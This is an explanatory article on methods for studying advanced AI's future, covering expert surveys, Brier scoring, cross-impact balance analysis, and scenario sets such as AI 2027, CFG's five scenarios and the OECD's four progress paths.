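# Scenarios, expert forecasts and thought experiments as ways of studying the future of advanced AI

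## What are the three methods, and what is each meant to deliver?

No society has yet been through the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), so people who study where it may lead rely on three main methods. Some write scenarios, which are reasoned accounts of ways the future could unfold. Some collect forecasts by asking AI researchers or practiced forecasters for probabilities and dates, then combining the answers. Others use thought experiments, in which they imagine a machine with some stated property and ask what would follow. All three methods are decades older than today's AI systems.

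The three methods differ most clearly in what they give the reader. A scenario exercise produces a set of stories. *An updated scenario typology* (van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues, 2003), which reviewed about 70 scenario studies, deliberately defines scenarios broadly, as accounts of possible futures written from differing views of the past, present and future. The stories don't have to be likely under this definition, and the *Scenario forecasting* chapter of OTexts' forecasting textbook allows each scenario a low probability of happening. Some teams discard the stories at the end because they wanted the thinking that went into them.

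Expert elicitation means asking informed people to estimate quantities under a set procedure. It produces a probability distribution, which assigns chances to different years or outcomes. A thought experiment produces a conditional argument that if a system had certain properties, certain consequences would follow. The person making the argument need not say when, or whether, such a system will exist.

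### One question, three kinds of answer

The question of what happens once AI systems automate AI research has become a practical one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI was doing 26% of the research and development work at Anthropic, a leading AI company, with people supervising only at a high level. In March the figure had been 1%. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI itself, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that helps build better AI).

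Chan and colleagues argue that if AI systems can do AI research, better systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce. That workforce builds still better systems, and the cycle may repeat until years of progress fit into months or less, which they call an intelligence explosion. They also describe four frictions that could slow this process: returns to research diminish, experiments and training need computing power and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and long training runs take time however good the researchers are.

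The argument about diminishing returns depends on one number, *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress fades if *r* is below 1, holds steady if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Central estimates from three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, the limited data available suggest that software advances alone would not cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. Readers who reject the conclusion can see which premise to dispute.

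METR (2025) had put a version of the same question to forecasters. With the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs expert panels, it recruited 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments and usually no specialism in AI. It asked them how likely it was that progress would triple in speed before 2029. METR defined progress as growth in "effective compute," the factor by which developers using older algorithms would have had to scale up computing power to match a newer model. Progress would count as tripling if effective compute grew by as large a factor in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The specialists' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI had already beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the medians moved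 to 20.5% and 18%. METR presents these 18 people's opinions as suggestive only, but because they are numerical, they can be scored against later events.

The scenario version draws on interviews. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, spoke to 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same path: AI speeds up programming, then handles pieces of research under human direction, then runs whole research cycles alone. After that their predictions diverged. A scenario team would keep the agreed path in every story and vary what comes next. In one story, the leading company holds back its best model because releasing it would help rivals, and outsiders learn of the acceleration late. In another, the company sells access because it needs revenue, and everyone speeds up together. In a third,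 the systems write excellent code but experiments stay slow, so progress continues at roughly its old pace.

None of these stories comes with a probability, but planners may not need one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), points out that defense planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on the odds. Experts at a July 2025 workshop took a similar view of automated AI research, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. They disagreed about how likely the dramatic outcomes were but still flagged a potential source of major strategic surprise. Some work combines scenarios and forecasts. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a dated storyline that its authors offered as their best guess, but it has two endings, "race" and "slowdown," and they added the second as a more hopeful alternative to the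 first.

Each kind of answer leaves a gap that the others partly fill. Readers can't infer from a median of 20% which bottleneck the forecasters had in mind. Knowing the value of *r* doesn't establish a date for full automation. The three stories give readers a good idea of what to watch for, but not of how likely each one is.

### Where the methods came from

Scenarios and one of the main techniques for eliciting expert judgment both began at RAND, where Herman Kahn developed scenarios for military planning after the Second World War. Pierre Wack took them up at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the early 1970s, when large firms tended to plan around one expected future. Admirers credit Wack's scenarios with helping Shell through the 1973 oil shock better than its competitors, though we can't know how Shell would have done without them. Shell later wrote global scenarios at head office,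 then narrower sets for its operating companies.

RAND researchers also devised the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's replies, and answer again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) traces polling about AI back to the field's founding conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, where attendees gave their views on future progress. Donald Michie surveyed an audience after a lecture and published the results in 1973. Large surveys of AI researchers are more recent. The best-known series began in 2016, and its 2023 round drew 2,778 respondents.

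In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1966) set out the thought experiment behind most of this debate. Good imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" for the result, and opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Chan and colleagues are in effect still working on Good's if-then argument, with data for some of the premises.

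### Why AI is hard for all three

The usual first step in forecasting is to find a class of similar past events and count how often each outcome occurred. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI, notes that the largest AI questions have no such class, because there are no past arrivals of transformative AI from which to count how often humanity came through safely. Scenario writers also lack a past sequence to model their stories on, and philosophers have no real case to compare with their imagined ones. Where a long record does exist, simple methods can work very well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. General intelligence has no agreed equivalent of the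 chess rating scale.

"High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a standard survey term, has no agreed definition. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined it as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defined it as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and its respondents' combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, HLMI means AI that beats humans at every *cognitive* task, and the median forecast was 2030. The 2047 and 2030 forecasts are therefore for different events, though the definitions cannot account for the whole gap because the surveys also differed in their respondents and dates.

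Forecasts can also go out of date within months. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert surveyed in late 2025 expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems shortly after the survey closed. Forecasters who follow AI full time also revise their forecasts quickly. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would arrive before 2029. By November 10, after METR's findings about Anthropic, he and his colleagues all thought it likely to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

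### Existence, deployment and transformation

Much apparent disagreement about AI timelines disappears once people say which event they are dating. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events. A capability *exists* once the first system has it, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* comes when widely used products and workflows include it. *Transformation* begins when it measurably changes productivity, labor markets, national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

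These events have sometimes been decades apart. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old lags will hold. Automated AI research is a special case because a company can immediately use an improved system in its own research. Progress could therefore accelerate a great deal before anyone outside the company has used that system.

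METR's small panel disagreed much more about AI's extreme effects on society than about its capabilities, and a survey limited to capability would have missed that larger disagreement. When told to assume AI that excels at month-long research projects, the specialists and the superforecasters nearly agreed about acceleration, which concerns capability. They were far apart on extreme social effects, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The specialists' median probabilities were above 18% for every such outcome, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap.

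### Dates, probabilities and scores

Forecasters often reduce a whole probability distribution to one year, and it matters which year they pick. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later decades. The mode, or most likely single year, is 2028. The median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, is 2030, because the first three years add up to only 45%. An author setting a story in the most probable year would choose 2028, while a survey organizer would record the same person's answer as 2030. Forecasts about AI tend to have a long tail of late dates, in case some obstacle takes a long time to overcome, so the median usually falls after the mode. A median is also not a prediction that the event will happen in that year. The researchers whose combined forecast reached 50% in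 2047 gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance of after 2047 or never.

Judging probabilities takes many forecasts, since a single event that someone put at 20% can happen or fail to happen without proving anything. One standard is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur: of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 20%, about one in five should happen. The Brier score adds a reward for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

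$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Suppose Ann and Ben both forecast the same ten yes-or-no questions, five of which turn out yes. Ann answers 50% to all ten. Ann is perfectly calibrated, but every answer misses by 0.5, for a score (the average squared miss) of 0.25. Ben gives 80% to five questions, four of which turn out yes, and 20% to the other five, one of which turns out yes. Ben is also perfectly calibrated, but eight answers miss by only 0.2 and two miss by 0.8, so the score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Lower is better, and Ben is the more useful adviser. Convergence Analysis cites a score of 0.207 for yes-or-no AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which is between Ben's score and Ann's.

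### What a comparison can test

The three methods produce very different outputs, but they can be compared on four tests. Reproducibility is whether a second team with the same method and information would reach much the same result. Bias is which errors of judgment a method encourages and which it corrects. Accuracy is how well its results have matched events. Updating is what users do with a forecast, scenario or argument when new evidence comes in.

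The tests do not apply equally to every method. Accuracy suits forecasts best, because a probability can be given a Brier score once the question resolves. If a scenario's authors never thought it likely, it has not failed when it doesn't happen, but they can fairly be blamed if events fall outside their whole set of scenarios. A conditional argument fails if its conclusion does not follow from its premises. If the premises merely never come true, the argument stays untested, as Good's argument about the ultraintelligent machine has been for most of the time since he wrote it.

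## How is a structured AI scenario built?

Ten yes-or-no questions about the future of AI allow 1,024 combinations of answers, far too many to write up or read. A scenario team must choose a few and explain how each could come about. Teams use four procedures for this, which differ in how many uncertainties the team considers, how it rules out combinations, and how much of its reasoning an outsider can check.

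### Two uncertainties, four stories

Intuitive logics is a workshop method and the simplest of the four. Lloyd and Schweizer (2013), in *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*, describe it in three steps. First, people with relevant expertise brainstorm the driving forces that could shape the future. Next, they choose the two uncertainties they consider most important and give each two opposite outcomes, which produces a grid with four cells. Finally, they write a story for each cell.

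Wright, Bradfield and Cairns break the process into eight stages in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*. The group first agrees on the issue and the time span. Participants then list driving forces, first alone and then together, and group related forces into clusters. In a housing example, interest rates, zoning rules and developers' interest in inner-city projects go into a cluster called "level of growth in inner city housing." An AI workshop might put chip supply, electricity prices and investors' confidence into a cluster about resources for training models. For each cluster, the group describes two extreme but believable outcomes. It then plots the clusters by impact and predictability and uses the two that matter most and are hardest to predict as the axes of the grid. Trends with a large but predictable impact make poor axes because they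 belong in all four stories. In the last three stages, the group fixes the extremes of the two axes, sketches the main features of each world, and splits into smaller teams to write the storylines, with the key events in order and the reasons for them.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used such a grid for its emissions scenarios in 2000. One axis ran from globalization to regionalism, and the other from conventional economic growth to sustainable development. The writers filled in the rest of each scenario by discussing what seemed plausible in that setting, so the details depend on the group's shared sense of how the world works. In the regional, conventional world, they expected continued reliance on cheap fossil fuels, slower economic growth and a large population. They expected the reverse in the global, sustainable world.

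Two-by-two grids are common in work on AI. The white paper *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) builds one from two questions, whether future advanced AI systems will be conscious and whether society will believe that they are. People may correctly recognize conscious machines as deserving moral concern or wrongly disregard them, and they may mistake machines that aren't conscious for conscious beings or correctly disregard them. This grid works well because people's beliefs can differ from the facts, so all four cells are possible. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) crosses the advance of AI with the development of workers' skills to get four scenarios for the job market in 2030. Those axes are less independent, since employers and schools will change what they teach as AI improves, and the grid doesn't show which cells this makes unlikely.

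The method's main advantage is that almost any group can use it. It also allows for breaks with the past, such as a technological breakthrough, that extending a trend line would miss. But two axes are very few for a subject like AI. The US National Park Service once nested a second grid inside the first and got 16 scenarios, which Lloyd and Schweizer call exceedingly rare. They doubt that people can keep many interacting variables in mind at once, which discussing each cell requires.

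Wright and colleagues worry that writers who reason forward from present causes tend to use familiar ones, so their stories are plausible but not very surprising. They suggest working backward instead. The team names an objective, imagines extreme success and extreme failure, and lists what could cause each. It then asks whether the outcome could be more extreme, and writes down why if it decides not. For example, a government might start from losing its power grid to an AI-run attack and search for causes. It might find some that a brainstorm about current trends would have missed.

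### Many variables, then cuts

Morphological analysis starts with more variables than a two-axis grid. The team lists the possible states of each variable, forms every combination, and removes the inconsistent ones. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used this method for five AI scenarios released in July 2025 because it wanted more than two dimensions. CFG describes its process in unusual detail.

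CFG's team began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about policy or investment. It then looked for a smaller group that were as causally independent of one another as possible. Public backlash against AI dropped out because it matters mainly through its effects on other parameters, such as the chance of a treaty. Job losses dropped out because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. Nine parameters remained:

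- AI agents that are reliable enough to be economically useful
- automated AI research and development
- guardrails against misuse
- scalable alignment, a reliable way to make AI systems share their developers' goals even when humans can no longer judge their work
- a narrow US lead over China
- a clear front-runner among developers
- powerful open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download
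- escalating rivalry between the US and China
- a multilateral safety agreement

CFG treated each parameter as a yes-or-no question with a stated threshold. Automated AI research, for example, counts as achieved when AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. A safety agreement counts only if it binds at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China.

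Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. CFG's team cut them by looking at pairs and triplets of values instead of whole scenarios. It rejected an arms race without automated AI research, on the grounds that governments would not treat AI as a top security priority unless progress was accelerating. It set aside worlds with neither automated research nor scalable alignment, because misalignment poses less danger when AI stays limited. It also ruled out a clear front-runner together with a narrow US lead, unless countries had agreed to coordinate development. (CFG defines a narrow lead as less than a year in its list of parameters and as at least a year in its explanation of this cut. Outsiders can catch the slip because CFG published both.)

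CFG also left out worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, although it considered them plausible. It thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers, and it wanted to keep the set small. The number of disasters in the finished scenarios therefore doesn't indicate how likely disaster is. CFG considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided against it.

A rule against one pair of values removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128 of the 512, and a rule against a triplet removes 64. Allowing for overlaps, the four cuts described here would leave 210. That is still far too many to write up, so the team grouped similar combinations into ten main narratives, discussing whether a change in one parameter would alter a story's lessons for policy or only its details. The written rules make part of the process easy to inspect, but the team still used its judgment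 to choose the final stories.

Expert feedback then changed the stories. CFG recruited 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, and deliberately left out people working in the AI industry. It sent them a first draft in September 2024 and held structured feedback sessions that November. Some who missed the sessions sent comments or joined calls between January and April 2025. CFG had assumed that a state-backed AI race would end in open conflict. Reviewers suggested that rival powers might instead settle into a long standoff, and CFG wrote both endings. The reviewers included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who later wrote a set of scenarios for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Similarities among the best-known AI scenarios are therefore weaker evidence than if the teams had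 worked independently.

The finished set has five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff. For readers, CFG's *The future of AI* arranges them by just two variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor dominates or several compete. Each scenario follows a dated sequence of events that splits into two endings. In Plateau, a fictional company called FrontierAI makes a last bet in 2027 on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending, the result disappoints, AI stocks crash, and cheap, modest AI tools spread through a calmer world. In the other, the training run succeeds, a rival releases the weights of a comparable model, and outsiders remove its safeguards, leading to a wave of automated hacking.

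In 2023, the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) combined morphological analysis with workshops. With more than 70 experts, it chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, making 32 combinations. Testing the outcomes against each other left 13 combinations, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) separates job losses from adoption, making six uncertainties, and scores each from 1 to 5. Its Slow Burn scenario, for instance, has 1 for capability, 4 for security and 3 for global cooperation, though even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than today's. GO-Science left new UK policies out of the scenarios so that officials could add their own and see how those policies would fare.

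Some teams replace the yes-or-no test with a score. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of civilization's long-term future, rated the consistency of each pair of values from 0 (none) to 3 (high) and kept only pairs that scored 2 or 3. Anthropic's chatbot Claude supplied arguments about the pairs, but people made the decisions. This left three scenarios for the global factors of economy, politics and society.

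Morphological analysis makes a team consider a wide range of combinations, including some that no one on the team would have proposed, and it leaves a record of what the team excluded. But its pairwise checks record only whether two values can coexist. They can't show which value drives the other, or what happens when several weak influences act in the same direction.

### Scoring how the variables push on each other

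Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, developed cross-impact balance (CIB) in 2001 to deal with influences of this kind. In *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009), he explains that the team first lists its variables and a few states for each. For each pair of states, experts then judge whether knowing only that one variable is in the first state would be a clue for or against the other variable being in the second. They answer with a whole number, usually between −3 (strongly restricts) and +3 (strongly promotes), where 0 means no direct influence. They consider only direct influences because the calculation accounts for the indirect ones.

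The following example and its numbers are invented. It has three variables with two states each: AI progress is fast or slow, rivalry between the leading countries is intense or mild, and government oversight is strict or light. Each row shows how one state affects the states in the columns.

| If this holds | Fast progress | Slow progress | Intense rivalry | Mild rivalry | Strict oversight | Light oversight |
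|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | – | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Slow progress | – | – | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Intense rivalry | +2 | −2 | – | – | −2 | +2 |
| Mild rivalry | −1 | +1 | – | – | +2 | −2 |
| Strict oversight | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 | – | – |
| Light oversight | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | – | – |

The imaginary experts think fast progress makes rivals more anxious (+2) and alarms governments, which tighten oversight somewhat (+1). Intense rivalry makes governments loosen the rules (−2 for strict oversight), and strict oversight slows progress (−2 for fast progress).

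To test a combination, the team picks out the rows for its three states and adds up each column. The total for a state is its impact score, and the scores for all the states of one variable make up that variable's impact balance. As a formula, the score that state *b* of variable *k* receives is

$$S_k(b)=\sum_{m\neq k}J_{mk}(s_m,b)$$

where the sum runs over all the other variables *m*, *s<sub>m</sub>* is the state that the combination gives to variable *m*, and *J* is the experts' judgment of how that state affects state *b*. The combination is consistent if, for every variable, no other state scores higher than the one it assumes. Ties are allowed.

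One possible combination is fast progress, intense rivalry and light oversight. Fast progress gets +2 from intense rivalry and +1 from light oversight, for a total of +3, against −3 for slow progress. Intense rivalry gets +2 from fast progress and +1 from light oversight, also for a total of +3, against −3 for its alternative. Light oversight gets −1 from fast progress and +2 from intense rivalry, for a total of +1, against −1 for strict oversight. Each assumed state scores higher than its alternative, so the combination is consistent and describes a race that sustains itself.

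A more hopeful world combines fast progress, mild rivalry and strict oversight. Strict oversight passes with a score of +3 (+1 from fast progress, +2 from mild rivalry). Fast progress fails because it scores −3 (−1 from mild rivalry, −2 from strict oversight) while slow progress scores +3. Mild rivalry also fails, because it scores −1 while intense rivalry scores +1 (+2 from fast progress, −1 from strict oversight). The combination is therefore inconsistent. Its inconsistency score is the largest gap between an assumed state and the highest-scoring state of the same factor, here 3 − (−3) = 6.

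With only eight possible combinations, the team can test them all. Only the race and its opposite (slow progress, mild rivalry and strict oversight) pass. Weimer-Jehle also describes a search that switches every failing variable to its highest-scoring state and then repeats the test. Starting from the hopeful world, and leaving a variable unchanged when its states tie, the search reaches the slow, mild, strict world in three rounds. The rounds are steps in searching the table, so they don't predict the order of events.

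The hopeful world could still happen even though it fails the test, but nothing in the table would sustain it. Anyone who believes in it can look for the missing force, perhaps a joint research program that keeps progress fast without a race. The results can also depend heavily on a single judgment. Suppose fast progress alarmed governments more, so that its effect on strict oversight was +3 instead of +1, and its effect on light oversight was −3. The original race would then fail because strict oversight would score higher than light oversight. A race under strict oversight would pass, but only just, with fast and slow progress tied at zero. Two experts who disagree about the future can use the table to trace their disagreement to one cell and argue about that.

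Real matrices are much larger. In Weimer-Jehle's own teaching example, which models how five acquaintances influence one another's opinions, only 2 of 243 combinations are consistent. Lloyd and Schweizer describe a 2013 climate study by Schweizer and a colleague with 13 variables of three states each, which required 13 × 12 × 9 = 1,404 judgments. The researchers therefore asked each expert only about their own field, and experts made at least 108 judgments in about an hour. A computer then scored all of the roughly 1.6 million combinations, and the researchers concentrated on the 1,000 most consistent. They found that the quality of governance strongly affected how hard it would be for societies to adapt to climate change. Earlier climate scenarios had treated governance superficially, and few of the experts had modeled it.

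Cross-impact balance (CIB) analysis is best at testing whether a scenario is internally consistent, but it takes a lot of work, and Weimer-Jehle warns that guesses made without much thought will produce worthless results. The test also favors stable worlds, whose parts support one another. That suits long-term climate trends better than AI, where a short, unstable transition might matter more than the state that follows. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) state a related limitation, that standard CIB does not model abrupt breaks from one regime to another. They add that a combination can pass the test and still make an incoherent story.

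Ross and Ross also tried to make the method cheaper by having a language model play the experts. In a test on Germany's energy transition to 2050, Google's Gemini 3 Flash simulated a panel of five specialists, under instructions to argue and not to agree too quickly. The panel scored 15 variables with three states each and gave a confidence level for every score. The researchers then ran the analysis many times with randomly altered scores, changing the least confident ones most, to see which pathways held up. Anyone can look up the reason for a particular score in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. But the simulated experts all share the same training, so their disagreements may be narrower than those of five people. Ross and Ross suggest that different AI models could play the experts.

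### One storyline, worked out in order

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, without a grid or matrix. They started with the period up to mid-2025 and continued until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. The second, more hopeful ending starts from roughly the same premises and also went through several versions.

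Because the story is written in order, each period has to follow from the one before. If a company trains a much larger model in one chapter, it must have built the data centers earlier. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain's Agent-1 takes 4 × 10²⁷ computing operations to train, 200 times the authors' figure for OpenAI's GPT-4. Readers can use figures like these to check the story against events, which the authors wanted because their stated goal was predictive accuracy.

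The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play companies, governments and others and act out their decisions. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The research behind the story appeared in separate supplements on questions such as what goals future AI systems might have.

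Causal detail is the strength of this approach. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that filling in the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed. Sarma and colleagues report a similar argument from supporters of step-by-step scenarios, who say that a critic has to name the step that seems implausible, which is more useful than rejecting the conclusion in general. Skeptics reply that a chain of individually plausible steps can still add up to an implausible whole. The procedure also covers few possible futures, because a full draft takes so much work that most branches never get written. Readers can't tell which branches the team considered and dropped.

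The same group, the AI Futures Project, used the technique for a different purpose in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced the scenario in July 2026, after about a year's work, and called it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Governments make all AI research public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030.

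It does contain predictions, however. The authors don't expect governments to adopt the plan, but they do forecast what would happen if governments did. Because the forecast takes the deal as given, readers can accept it even if they think Washington and Beijing will never reach such a deal. They would disagree with it if they thought secret AI projects would wreck the deal within a year. The authors published supplements on covert projects and on verification to answer such doubts.

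This kind of exercise has been called "scenario scrutiny." A person with a policy proposal tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds, and often discovers that it is less likely to work, or has worse side effects, than it seemed. The scenario compares Plan A with four other ways the US could respond, labeled B, C, D and S. Tóth Csaba, commenting on the announcement, thought it had missed the option that the US government might take over the AI companies. The main weakness of a storyline is that writing one path carefully, though it can expose that path's flaws, doesn't guarantee that the writer has considered the main alternatives.

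### Four speeds of progress

The OECD's scenarios, published in February 2026, mainly vary how fast AI improves. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) developed them in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* by combining a review of research, interviews with nine technical experts, standard foresight exercises and extrapolated trends. The OECD's wider expert group on AI futures then reviewed the drafts. The scenarios differ in what AI can do in 2030 and how much help it needs.

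| Path | What leading AI systems can do in 2030 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly complete a range of tasks that take people hours, with reliability problems | Give detailed prompts and context, and review the work |
| Progress slows | Complete well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Define the tasks and check important decisions |
| Progress continues | Complete many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Set the general direction and limits |
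| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and revise their own strategic plans | Collaborate where necessary |

Hobbs and colleagues made the paths concrete with METR's measure of task length, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that AI can complete half the time. In the stalled path, this length doubles once more and then stops growing. In the slow path each doubling takes 30% longer, and in the accelerating path each doubling comes 10% faster than the last. For software work in mid-2030, the task length would be about 4 hours if progress stalls, 2 days if it slows and more than a month if it accelerates. They also rated every path on nine abilities, from language to handling physical objects, with 5 as the human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. In the accelerating path, AI reaches 5 on seven abilities and 4 on the two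 that involve physical manipulation and robots.

These paths assume that some abilities will keep improving faster than others, as they do now. Because that could change, each path has two variants. Examples include variants with simple robots, AI that still can't learn on the job, and superintelligence. Hobbs and colleagues also give arguments for and against the paths and draw historical parallels. The speed of passenger aircraft rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then leveled off at about 500 knots, as AI abilities might. They compare the fastest path to DNA sequencing, which became cheaper at an accelerating rate for two decades.

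A scenario set based on the speed of AI progress is easy to compare with new measurements and easy for other groups to reuse, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* did with the OECD scenarios. Such a set is less useful for political questions, such as who controls the technology or whether countries cooperate, which GO-Science and CFG included in their sets from the start. The experts interviewed for the OECD scenarios mostly expected something between the slow and continuing paths, but all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities and concluded that the evidence they collected up to October 2025 could not rule out any of the four scenarios.

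The path in which progress stalls was already out of date when the paper appeared. GO-Science cites METR's finding that by February 2026 leading models could complete, half the time, software tasks that take people about 12 hours. That is three times the length this path allowed for mid-2030. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the OECD team described.

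## How do surveys and forecasting panels turn opinion into numbers?

The OECD team consulted experts but published no probabilities, whereas the organizers of surveys and forecasting panels ask informed people for numbers directly. To produce an estimate such as "50% by 2047," they have to decide whom to ask, how to phrase the question, how to turn a few answers into a full forecast, and how to combine thousands of forecasts into one. Some of these choices change the result by decades.

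### Who answers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known survey series on the future of AI. For the October 2023 round, Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They collected about 21,800 names and emailed 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. A pilot had shown that payment raised the response rate substantially, so they offered everyone $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes.

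With a response rate that low, the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Researchers who fear AI, for example, may be keener to fill in a survey about it. The invitation therefore described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it. A more direct check in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey shows that researchers already worried about AI didn't produce the median 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as the whole sample.

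Other differences between people who responded and people who didn't are harder to rule out. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also underrepresented. Most of the traits they checked had no statistically significant link to forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is somewhat reassuring. But companies build the most advanced systems, and their staff may know things that university researchers don't.

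This problem has probably grown. In September 2026, AI Impacts published a newer round, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, or 10%. It analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The combined forecast now gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. The organizers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old at publication, which is a long time in this field.

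### From three points to a curve

To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues gave each person a random selection of the questions. In 2023 they had 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about "full automation of labor," the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They also asked about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a website that handles payments. Each respondent saw four of these, so each task got about 250 estimates.

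Questions about dates came in two formats. Half the respondents got fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half got fixed years and estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last figure was 40 years. An earlier round introduced this difference by mistake, and the team kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.) The fixed-years format consistently produces later dates.

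To clean the data, Grace and colleagues then discarded answers that gave lower probabilities for later years, since anything feasible within 10 years is also feasible within 20. They recorded "never" as 100 million years.

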